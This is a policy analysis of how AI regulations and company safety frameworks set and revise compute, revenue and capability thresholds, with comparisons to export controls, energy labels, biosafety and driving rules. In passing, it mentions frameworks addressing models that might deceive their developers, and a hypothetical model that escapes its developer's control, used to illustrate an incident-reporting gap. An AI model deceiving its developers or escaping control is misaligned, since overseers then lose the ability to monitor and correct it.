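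Few regulators revise anything that often. If the office cut the cap from 20% of a company's computing power to 10% after three months, the company would have to stop or shrink projects already under way, and the cap could change twice during a six-month training run. The sponsors could fairly reply that a cap on self-improvement has to change quickly because they fear that progress itself will speed up. The office will need recent data to make these changes, and the bill's monthly reports from developers, checked by independent evaluators, seem designed to supply it.

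Becker also said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, without naming them. If the final text used a ranking, its coverage would never go out of date. But it would give companies poor early warning, which is a priority in SB 53, since the sixth-fastest company could enter the tier only because a rival slowed down.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the new under secretary "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The under secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish the reasons. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to duties arising later.

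The under secretary can only raise the thresholds, but the review criteria may call for lowering them. She must set each threshold where it best covers the models and developers that present a catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, taking account of inflation and of advances in algorithms and hardware. Inflation is a good reason to raise a revenue threshold, but better algorithms are often a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the under secretary found that models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could now do what had worried Congress at 10^26, the criteria would require her to lower the threshold, which she has no power to do. The summary from the Office of Representative Trahan has the same mismatch, describing a power to increase thresholds that is "calibrated to reach" the developers who present catastrophic risk.

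A mistaken increase might also be hard to undo. If she raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26 and regretted it a year later, a company could argue that going back to 10^26 would be a decrease.

An under secretary who could lower the compute line would mostly be restoring the coverage that Congress voted for, because better training methods let companies fall below the line every year without any official deciding to excuse them. The argument for the restriction is that duties under the bill carry heavy penalties. One can reasonably think that only elected legislators should impose them on new companies, whereas an official may safely excuse companies that turn out to be harmless. California's legislators seem to have had a similar worry when they limited the Attorney General's power in the July draft. But this argument assumes that a line covers the same things until somebody moves it.

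Congress could keep control by letting her lower the compute line only as far as measured progress in training methods justified, or by giving itself time to object to a change, as the EU does. It could also let her lower the line only for the transparency duties, so that the expensive duties still applied only to the developers Congress itself had described.

The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending. On 19 November 2026, Representative Trahan released an outline of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the updated version the least prescriptive of three serious federal proposals, and note that Representative Obernolte, who introduced the July bill, has not formally joined it. They don't discuss whether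 the regulator could now lower a threshold, so the objection above applies to the July text but may not apply to the updated version.

Another proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would give more discretion to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills but object that most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

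### Companies rewriting their own tiers

A company needs nobody's permission to change its thresholds. Between the start of 2025 and late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each changed theirs more than once.

In its main revision, in April 2025, OpenAI cut its four risk ratings to two, High and Critical, saying that Low and Medium played no part in its decisions. This simplified the system more than it loosened it. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability and said it would rely on its usage rules instead, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. That loosened a commitment, because usage rules apply to customers and don't stop OpenAI from releasing a very persuasive model. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the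 danger had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Google DeepMind did the opposite on persuasion in September 2025, when it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, defined as a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings on a large scale. Two companies with access to much the same research thus made opposite changes to how they treated the same danger within six months. The EU's Code of Practice has since constrained OpenAI's approach by requiring signatories to assess harmful manipulation, among other risks.

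The September revision also extended Google DeepMind's safety reviews to some large internal deployments, and the April 2026 version added lower thresholds. Both changes tightened the framework. An earlier revision, from February 2025, tightened it in some ways and loosened it in another. It recommended a level of security for each threshold and began to address models that might deceive their developers, but it said that Google's adoption of the measures could depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The company reasoned that protecting one developer's models does little good if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another.

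On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's parameters. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need ASL-3. The change may have been sensible, because such employees are very hard to stop, but making it just before the standard had to be met invites suspicion.

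Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026. In its earlier policies, it had promised to stop training or releasing a model if it couldn't provide the safeguards that the model's level required. In the new policy, it dropped this as a general promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it no longer made sense for one company to make commitments alone while its competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals.

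Kaplan has a point that if one careful company stopped while several others continued, the world might be no safer and would have lost a careful company at the frontier. But competition was already obvious in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise, and a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. The new reports give outsiders more information, but the company gives up the rule that would have forced it to act on bad news.

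In these revisions, the companies mostly tightened their policies by adding new dangers and thresholds, and loosened them where a commitment would have put them at a disadvantage to rivals. One would expect this from companies that take the risks seriously and also compete with each other, though there are too few documents here to establish a rule.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On that wording, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. The FRONTIER Act has a similar 30-day rule, but it would also set minimum requirements by regulation, which a company could not remove by revising its framework.

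Under the bill, changes to the government's own thresholds take effect after a delay and apply only to later duties. A similar rule could be a simple improvement for companies' thresholds. If a loosened threshold applied only to models whose training had not yet begun, a company could still correct a bad policy but would gain nothing by loosening a threshold that its newest model was about to cross. Changes that tighten a policy could take effect at once.

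### Computers, refrigerators and laboratories

Governments faced the same problem before they regulated AI. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers by their theoretical speed, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). From 1996 exporters could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India without an individual licence. President Clinton raised the limit to 12,300 in 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, and to 85,000 in January 2001. On average, the limit doubled about every 17 months.

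Ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop fell under some of them when it launched in 1999. Congress had meanwhile made the threshold slower to raise. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the same group of countries, and the president had to wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising that threshold. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

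In 2001, after these increases, a 7,000-MTOPS computer was as useful for designing weapons as it had been in 1996, but so many companies sold such machines that the United States could no longer keep them from anybody. In 1998 Congress's auditors criticised the study behind the 1996 limits for failing to assess how countries of concern could use the computers, and for giving too little evidence that controlling them had become impossible. A regulator who wants to raise an AI threshold should have to address both points separately. Wide availability may be a good reason to stop restricting a model, but it is not evidence that the model is safe, and it may be a reason to spend more on defences.

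The EU's energy label had the opposite problem, because its scale left no room at the top for better products. The label began in the 1990s with classes from A to G. As appliances improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ instead of moving the boundaries, until most new refrigerators had some kind of A and buyers could easily mistake a mediocre A+ model for an excellent one. In March 2021 the EU returned to A to G for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. A refrigerator that had been rated A+++ might now be rated C, with no change in its electricity use.

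The more useful part of the reform is its rule for future revisions. When the Commission introduces a new scale, it must leave class A empty, and it aims for the scale to last at least ten years. It must review the scale once 30% of the products sold in the EU are in class A, or 50% are in A and B together, if it expects further progress. Everyone can therefore anticipate a revision, and manufacturers know that an early improvement will earn a class that their competitors can't yet reach. The Code of Practice does something similar, though weaker, by requiring a developer to define at least one tier above its present models.

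A crowding rule would suit an AI tier meant to identify the leaders. For example, a legislature could require a review whenever more than 20 companies had models above the threshold. The same rule would be a mistake for a tier meant to identify danger. If 20 companies had models that could help a novice make a weapon, raising the threshold until only three remained in the tier would not make the public safer.

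The World Health Organization went further in December 2020, in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*. Earlier editions had sorted microbes into four risk groups and laboratories into four biosafety levels. The danger depends on what people do with a microbe as well as which microbe it is. Growing large quantities of a virus, for example, is much riskier than testing a sample in which a chemical has already killed it. But many readers assumed that the groups and levels matched, so that a microbe in risk group 3 always needed a level 3 laboratory. Some laboratories in poorer countries had also built expensive facilities they could not afford to maintain.

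Under the new manual, each laboratory assesses the risk of its particular work. Every laboratory meets core requirements and adds "heightened control measures" if the assessment shows they are needed. Only the most dangerous work needs maximum containment. Safeguards are still roughly ranked, but a microbe's class no longer automatically determines the class of building it must be handled in.

Anthropic has done something close to this. It modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels in 2023, and later decided that fixed lists of controls were too rigid. The WHO's reasoning supports that decision up to a point, because a model's danger also depends on who can use it and with what tools. But a laboratory that assesses its own risks usually works with familiar microbes, often under a national regulator that still enforces numbered levels. An AI company assesses something new, and may be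 the only one with the evidence. Giving up fixed levels therefore prevents less waste in AI than in biology, and weakens accountability more.

### A stable line or an accurate one

A stable threshold lets a company plan a training run, hire compliance staff and know its duties a year ahead. It also gives lobbyists fewer chances to reopen the argument. An accurate threshold continues to cover the models it was meant to cover. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a regulator loses by waiting.

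| Time since the line was last correct | How far it is now too high |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 8 times |
| 2 years and 6 months | 13 times |

The last row shows what the FRONTIER Act's timetable would allow even if the under secretary could lower the compute line, because reviews happen every two years and come with a delay of about six months. By then, a line set at 10^26 would have to drop below 10^25 to catch models with the same performance.

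Quarterly revision is less precise than its much better results in the table suggest, because the halving time is so uncertain that after a year a line could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3 times too high. Moving it by 30% every quarter would give companies four new numbers a year, without much confidence that any of them was right. For a compute line, the evidence seems to support a review about once a year at most, with a short delay. Limits on self-improvement may need faster changes, because a regulator could directly measure how a company was using its computers.

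A legislature could also make the changes predictable instead of rare. The law might set the line at 10^26 and halve it every January, unless the regulator publishes reasons to stop or speed up the schedule. A company planning a model for 2029 would know today which line to expect. Halving once a year is slower than the central estimate, so the line would still lag, but much less than a fixed one.

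The schedule's drawback is that each step brings in smaller companies. At the prices used earlier, a run at 2.5 × 10^25 operations costs about $35 million instead of $140 million, and cheaper chips would reduce that further. The schedule would therefore work best for duties such as publishing a short report or disclosing an incident. For audits and licences, the legislature could keep a separate test of the developer's size and raise that threshold with inflation.

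## When jurisdictions draw different lines

California, New York and Illinois all set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. If California alone adopted Anthropic's proposal and lowered its threshold to 10^25, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would count as a frontier model in California but not in New York or Illinois. Revising a threshold can keep it accurate, but each legislature revises its own, so thresholds that are now the same may diverge.

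Two schemes are incompatible if a developer can't work out a product's class and duties under one from its class under the other. This is a weaker condition than legal conflict, where obeying one law means breaking another. Conflicts over AI tiers are rare so far, because a company can usually satisfy both laws by obeying the stricter one. The usual burden is finding out what each law requires and doing similar work in several forms.

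### Four kinds of mismatch

In the simplest mismatch, jurisdictions set different thresholds for the same quantity. The EU and California both count training operations, so a developer can use roughly the same calculation for both.

Laws can also differ in what they classify. The EU's systemic-risk class covers models, California's law covers models and the companies that train them, South Korea's safety duties apply to AI systems, and China's registration rules apply to services. One model can run a chatbot, a tutoring app and a search engine, so a single model in the EU's class might correspond to three registered services in China.

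**Different measures** are harder to deal with, because no formula converts revenue into compute. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If chip rental prices had halved, the same run would have cost $70 million and the law would not have covered the model.

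Finally, two laws can use the same label but impose different duties. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. Suppose a developer confirms at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has stolen a frontier model's parameters and that the theft has led to an injury. The final text of the RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, gives the developer 72 hours to report, until noon on Thursday. California allows 15 days, until 16 March. A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the theft within five days of learning of it, even if nobody had been hurt.

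### The lines side by side

| | Measure | Value | Unit | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^25 | Model | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California | Training compute; for heavier duties, revenue | More than 10^26; more than $500 million a year | Model and developer | Report on each new model and on incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
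| New York | As in California | As in California | Model and developer | Similar, with faster incident reports; large developers also file details of their owners and pay towards the regulator's costs |
| Illinois | As in California | As in California | Model and developer | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
| South Korea | Training compute, plus tests of how advanced and risky the system is | At least 10^26 | System | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report to the science ministry |
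| China | Type of service | No number; public services able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Service | Security assessment and registration |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Training compute; for the "large" tier, revenue and AI spending over three years | More than 10^26; more than $50 million and at least $1 billion | Model and developer | Report on each new model and on incidents; large developers add a safety framework and yearly audit |

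South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027. Illinois's framework and audit duties follow in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under China's scheme, in force since August 2023, registration depends on whether the public uses a model, not on how capable it is. A company must register a small public chatbot, but not a very large model that it uses only inside its own factories.

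The table leaves out exemptions, which also differ between states. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, and California does not. A university is unlikely to be able to pay for a training run above 10^26, but one that did would be a frontier developer in California and exempt in New York.

### Three invented developers

**A large software company** earns $30 billion a year, and its biggest model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. The model falls in the EU's systemic-risk class but below the compute threshold in the three American states' laws and the FRONTIER Act, so those laws wouldn't cover it regardless of the company's revenue. South Korea's duties for the largest systems wouldn't apply either, but the company would have to tell Korean users that they were dealing with generative AI. In China, it would have to register a chatbot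 built on the model before offering it to the public.

**A small laboratory** has spent $900 million and taken in $40 million in revenue over three years, and has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The EU puts it in the same class as the software company. Fines there can reach €15 million even for a small firm, so a single fine could exceed the laboratory's yearly revenue.

In California and New York, the laboratory is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about the model and report incidents. But both statutes impose civil penalties only on large frontier developers, so neither state could fine the laboratory under those provisions if it reported nothing. The FRONTIER Act could be stricter, since the summary from the Office of Representative Trahan describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day without limiting them to large developers. South Korea's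 safety duties would apply if the system also met the tests of how advanced and risky it was.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If an unrelated developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, a company that fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25 stays below the threshold of 3 × 10^25. If the company had instead used those 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model from scratch, it would have been in the systemic-risk class. The original developer still has EU duties for the base model.

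Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model under the California Legislature's definition. But neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so neither is a frontier developer, and nobody has to report on the model. New York's wording has the same effect. South Korea's law refers to the cumulative compute behind a system, so its wording could cover the fine-tuner.

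The software company and the laboratory have very different duties mostly because jurisdictions set different numerical thresholds, and legislators could remove that difference by agreeing on a single threshold. The fine-tuner's case would still be difficult, because jurisdictions define the model's maker differently.

### Three ways to approve a Level 3 car

Regulators of automated driving have dealt with such mismatches for longer. The United States, Europe and China all recognise something like SAE's Level 3, but they differ in who decides whether a car may use it.

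In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard sets how well an automated system must drive. The federal government can order a recall if it finds a defect, and states decide whether to require permits.

European countries, Japan and others use type approval, in which an authority checks a design before anyone may sell it. UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020, sets the conditions for cars that keep their lane without supervision. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop itself, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request. J3016 requires no such stop and doesn't fix the delay. The UN regulation therefore added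 testable requirements to J3016's description of what the driver and the car each do.

China approves individual car models for use in specified places. Four government bodies announced a pilot programme in November 2023, and the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025. One could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Both could do so only on specified roads, with designated companies operating the cars.

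China has also been quicker to police labels. After a fatal crash in March 2025 involving a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, the ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do. Companies soon replaced phrases such as "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in their advertising. California's case against Tesla's product names took more than three years from accusation to decision.

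Mercedes-Benz took its Drive Pilot system through two of these regimes. Germany's vehicle authority approved it under Regulation 157 in December 2021. Nevada accepted the company's own certification in January 2023, and California granted a permit that June. Mercedes did not offer the system elsewhere in the United States, and each approval covered only a small part of the market. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in early 2026, but press reports attributed this to low demand and high costs, so the case doesn't show that differing rules were the cause.

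### The same software under four regimes

The treatment of Tesla's driver-assistance software varies widely by jurisdiction. In the United States, the company could release "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" without federal approval. In China, it dropped the English name in March 2025 and called the feature "intelligent assisted driving". In Europe, the software needed approval before release, which Tesla was still seeking through the Dutch vehicle authority at the end of 2025.

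South Korea applied different rules to the same software depending on where the car was built. Under its trade agreement with the United States, it accepts American-built cars that meet American federal standards, so Tesla switched the feature on for eligible American-built cars in November 2025. Most Teslas sold in Korea come from Shanghai, and those didn't qualify because they had to meet Korean rules.

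Tesla responded differently in each place. It changed the name in China, applied for approval in Europe, and used the trade agreement in Korea.

### Following the strictest rule everywhere

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains why companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide without any treaty. The market has to be too valuable to leave, and the regulator has to be able to write and enforce stricter rules than those elsewhere. The rules must also target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, selling one version of the product everywhere has to be cheaper or more practical than selling separate versions.

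A training run fits the last condition well, since a developer would not spend $140 million on a model and then train a second one with fewer operations for Europe. It also needs to run a safety test only once. But it can meet many of the other duties differently in each country. It could send the Commission a detailed risk report and publish nothing elsewhere, or release a feature to American customers while it finished the European paperwork.

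The evidence from AI is mixed. Most leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, as the theory predicts, but several had written safety frameworks before the Code existed. Bradford also describes governments copying EU laws, which South Korea did in part. It borrowed the EU's idea of special duties for high-impact uses but chose the American figure of 10^26 for its largest systems.

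Something like the Brussels effect may be happening within the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws have created a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in those states and nationwide. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because the classes match but the duties differ. A developer needs to classify itself only once, and it could satisfy most of the duties by meeting New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere and sharing its Illinois audit with the other states.

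The states didn't always converge on the strictest rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York replaced its definition of a large developer with California's and cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its faster incident reporting requirement. A sponsor who wants other states to copy a bill has a reason to make it easy to adopt, even if that means weakening it.

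### Separate products and late launches

Companies sell different versions of a product in different jurisdictions when that costs less than following the strictest rule everywhere. Nvidia's chips for China are the clearest example. Software is even easier to split because a company can switch off a feature in specific countries.

In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its AI features in the EU, blaming the bloc's competition rules, and it brought them to European iPhones the following spring. Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models from companies based in the EU. These decisions concerned competition and data law more than capability tiers, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators for a delay, but they show that a firm can keep a model out of Europe if it dislikes the terms.

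Users lose something when a launch is late, but lawmakers sometimes intend the delay. If a developer needs two more months to test a model for the EU, European customers wait while people elsewhere try it first, and regulators may learn from what goes wrong. The delay is harder to defend if the developer spends those months reformatting existing test results.

### Mutual recognition and trade law

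Under mutual recognition, jurisdictions accept each other's approvals. The UN agreement behind Regulation 157 already requires countries that apply the regulation to accept each other's type approvals. This works because they share both the test and the definition of passing. The United States and China aren't parties to that agreement, but both belong to a later one that lets each country keep its own approval method. UN negotiators have therefore drafted matching texts for automated driving under the two agreements, one for type approval and one that also suits self-certification.

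Korea's recognition of American standards worked differently. Those standards have no specific rules for supervised self-driving software, so accepting them left that software without a specific rule in Korea. AI legislators would face the same problem if the EU treated compliance with California's law as sufficient. The software company's model at 4 × 10^25 would comply automatically, since California requires nothing for it.

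Accepting another jurisdiction's test results is safer than accepting its classifications. The EU could accept a Californian evaluator's results on how well a model helps with cyberattacks, then apply its own threshold to them. Similarly, the AI Act already lets testing bodies in another country assess high-risk systems if the EU has an agreement with that country.

Trade law gives governments another reason to converge. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must generally base their technical rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. Peru used this requirement to win a dispute in 2002, and the EU had to change a rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species. The international food standard allowed other species to be sold under names such as "Pacific sardines".

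An AI developer would have a harder case. The agreement covers goods, but a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, and the rules for services are looser. There is also no international standard that sets a compute threshold. A country could also argue that a standard didn't suit its aims, much as the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management.

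### Clauses that line up automatically

California's SB 53 includes one way to reduce duplicate incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal rules, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules. A developer that makes this declaration and then breaks the federal rules also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer meet the standard for equivalence.

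New York has nearly the same clause but also requires a copy of each federal report. Its 72-hour deadline could make the clause harder to use. A federal rule allowing 15 days would match California's deadline, but New York could reasonably deny that the rule is equivalent to its own.

This arrangement is sensible and takes little effort, because the state keeps its protection if the federal government repeals its rule. But it covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to meet each state's requirements for safety frameworks and model reports. One well-written document could probably satisfy several states' requirements.

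### The argument over pre-emption

Pre-emption settles differences by letting a higher level of government displace the rules of a lower one. California's SB 53, for example, overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if those rules were adopted in 2025 or later.

The US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state laws to avoid "50 discordant" standards (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The Justice Department set up a task force for this in January 2026, Alston & Bird notes. Because an executive order can't repeal a state law, the task force still has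 to persuade judges.

Congress has considered narrower clauses since then. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have put a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The FRONTIER Act replaced this with a ban on "new substantive obligations" concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and its section on state law has no expiry date. Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They had not published the text.

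Supporters of pre-emption have a good argument that the federal government should set the rules. A model trained in California serves customers in every state, so Californian legislators in effect make rules for people who can't vote for them. The federal government also has intelligence about foreign attackers and weapons that state agencies lack. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the June draft would set a single standard with several enforcers, because state attorneys general could sue under the federal law. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the federal centre that would run the scheme, compared with its current $15 million.

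Opponents reply that the states acted because Congress didn't. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, Capitol News Illinois reports. States can also correct mistakes sooner, and a federal law that sets a ceiling would stop them from doing so. The June draft drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)).

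The burden of the existing patchwork is easy to exaggerate, because the three state laws use the same classes and New York deliberately brought its law closer to California's. The argument for pre-emption is stronger when applied to future laws. If California caps the computing power used for self-improvement and other states set their own caps, a company might have to reorganise its research to satisfy all of them. But the FRONTIER Act might not block such caps, since a cap on computing power isn't obviously a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports.

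The word "new" in the bill is also unclear. The sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But a state that imposed its duties before the federal act passed could argue that they weren't new. Courts would have to decide, and until they did, companies would face the uncertainty that pre-emption was meant to remove.

Trahan's office compares the June draft's joint enforcement to the Clean Air Act, which could also be a model for a compromise on standards. The act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can apply for federal permission to set stricter ones, which other states may copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards instead of fifty. This works only if the federal government grants the permission and leaves it in place, and in 2025 Congress revoked several of California's permissions.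 The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent for AI.

### Experiments and gaps

The usual defence of divergence is that states can try different rules and learn from each other. Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will inform federal policy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a similar case for starting with transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

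However, comparing states is a poor way to test these rules, because the same few companies operate in all of them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an audit. If their safety practices improve, Californians will benefit too, so researchers can't compare audited companies in one state with unaudited ones in another. At best, they could compare developers before and after the audits began, but models and much else would also be changing during that time.

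Regulators can learn more from differences in what one company must report. If a developer tells New York about an incident after three days and California after 15, officials could compare the two reports to see what the extra time added. If the early report was nearly complete, California could shorten its deadline. If it was mostly wrong, New York could ask for a brief first notice and a fuller account later. The comparison would take little extra work because both states allow officials to share the reports with other governments, though they keep them from the public.

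Differences between jurisdictions do the most harm when each regulator leaves a case to another, as with the fine-tuned model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations. A federal law could create a much larger gap for models at or below 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act's duties begin above that threshold, but the U.S. House text's ban on state obligations refers to AI models and developers generally, with no compute threshold.

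Suppose a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control and nobody was hurt. The federal bill wouldn't require a report, because the model is too small. If California had lowered its own threshold to 10^25 and broadened its definition of an incident after the bill became law, the developer could argue that these were new obligations and that Congress had preempted them. The developer might then not have to report the escape to either government. The July bill lets the under secretary raise the federal threshold but not lower it, and each increase would add to the models on which neither government could demand a report.

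Congress could close this gap by limiting pre-emption to the developers and models that the federal duties cover. States could then regulate below the federal line, and companies above it would still follow one set of rules. Smaller developers would have to follow several states' laws, though they can least afford the lawyers. Congress could reduce their legal costs by requiring any state that regulates below the line to use the federal definitions and reporting form.
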